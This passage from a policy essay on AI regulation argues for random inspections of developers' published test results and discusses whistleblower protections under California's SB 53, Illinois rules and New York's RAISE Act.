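No AI law yet provides for random inspections, even though they might be the cheapest way to make companies more honest in the records they write. California's workplace safety agency used to pick some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared these businesses with similar ones that the agency had not picked, and found that the inspected businesses had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

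An inspector could pick published test results at random and ask for the logs behind them. Suppose a developer publishes 100 results a year and ten of them are wrong. An inspector who checks five has about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and one who checks 20 has about a 90% chance. The developer would not know which results the inspector would choose, so it would have to be ready to support them all. The AI Office could probably do something like this with its existing powers if it tied each request to checking compliance. California's Office of Emergency Services would need a new law to do it.

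Inspections and audits start from what a company has written. Only an insider is likely to know about a test that the company never recorded, or a warning that managers ignored. SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done. Similar rules take effect in Illinois in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes such protections as common in the state and international laws it compares. New York's RAISE Act has none, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

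Whistleblowers can be very valuable to an investigation, but investigators can't count on one coming forward, and those who do take a serious personal risk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The firings don't by themselves show retaliation, but colleagues who were thinking of speaking up will have noticed them.

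SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's broader whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and an unmonitored test may be dangerous but legal. The same gap affects the evaluators now working inside OpenAI, who are not its employees and are bound by agreements about what they may publish. Legislators could close it by extending the protection to anyone who works on a developer's premises or systems, including contractors and outside assessors.
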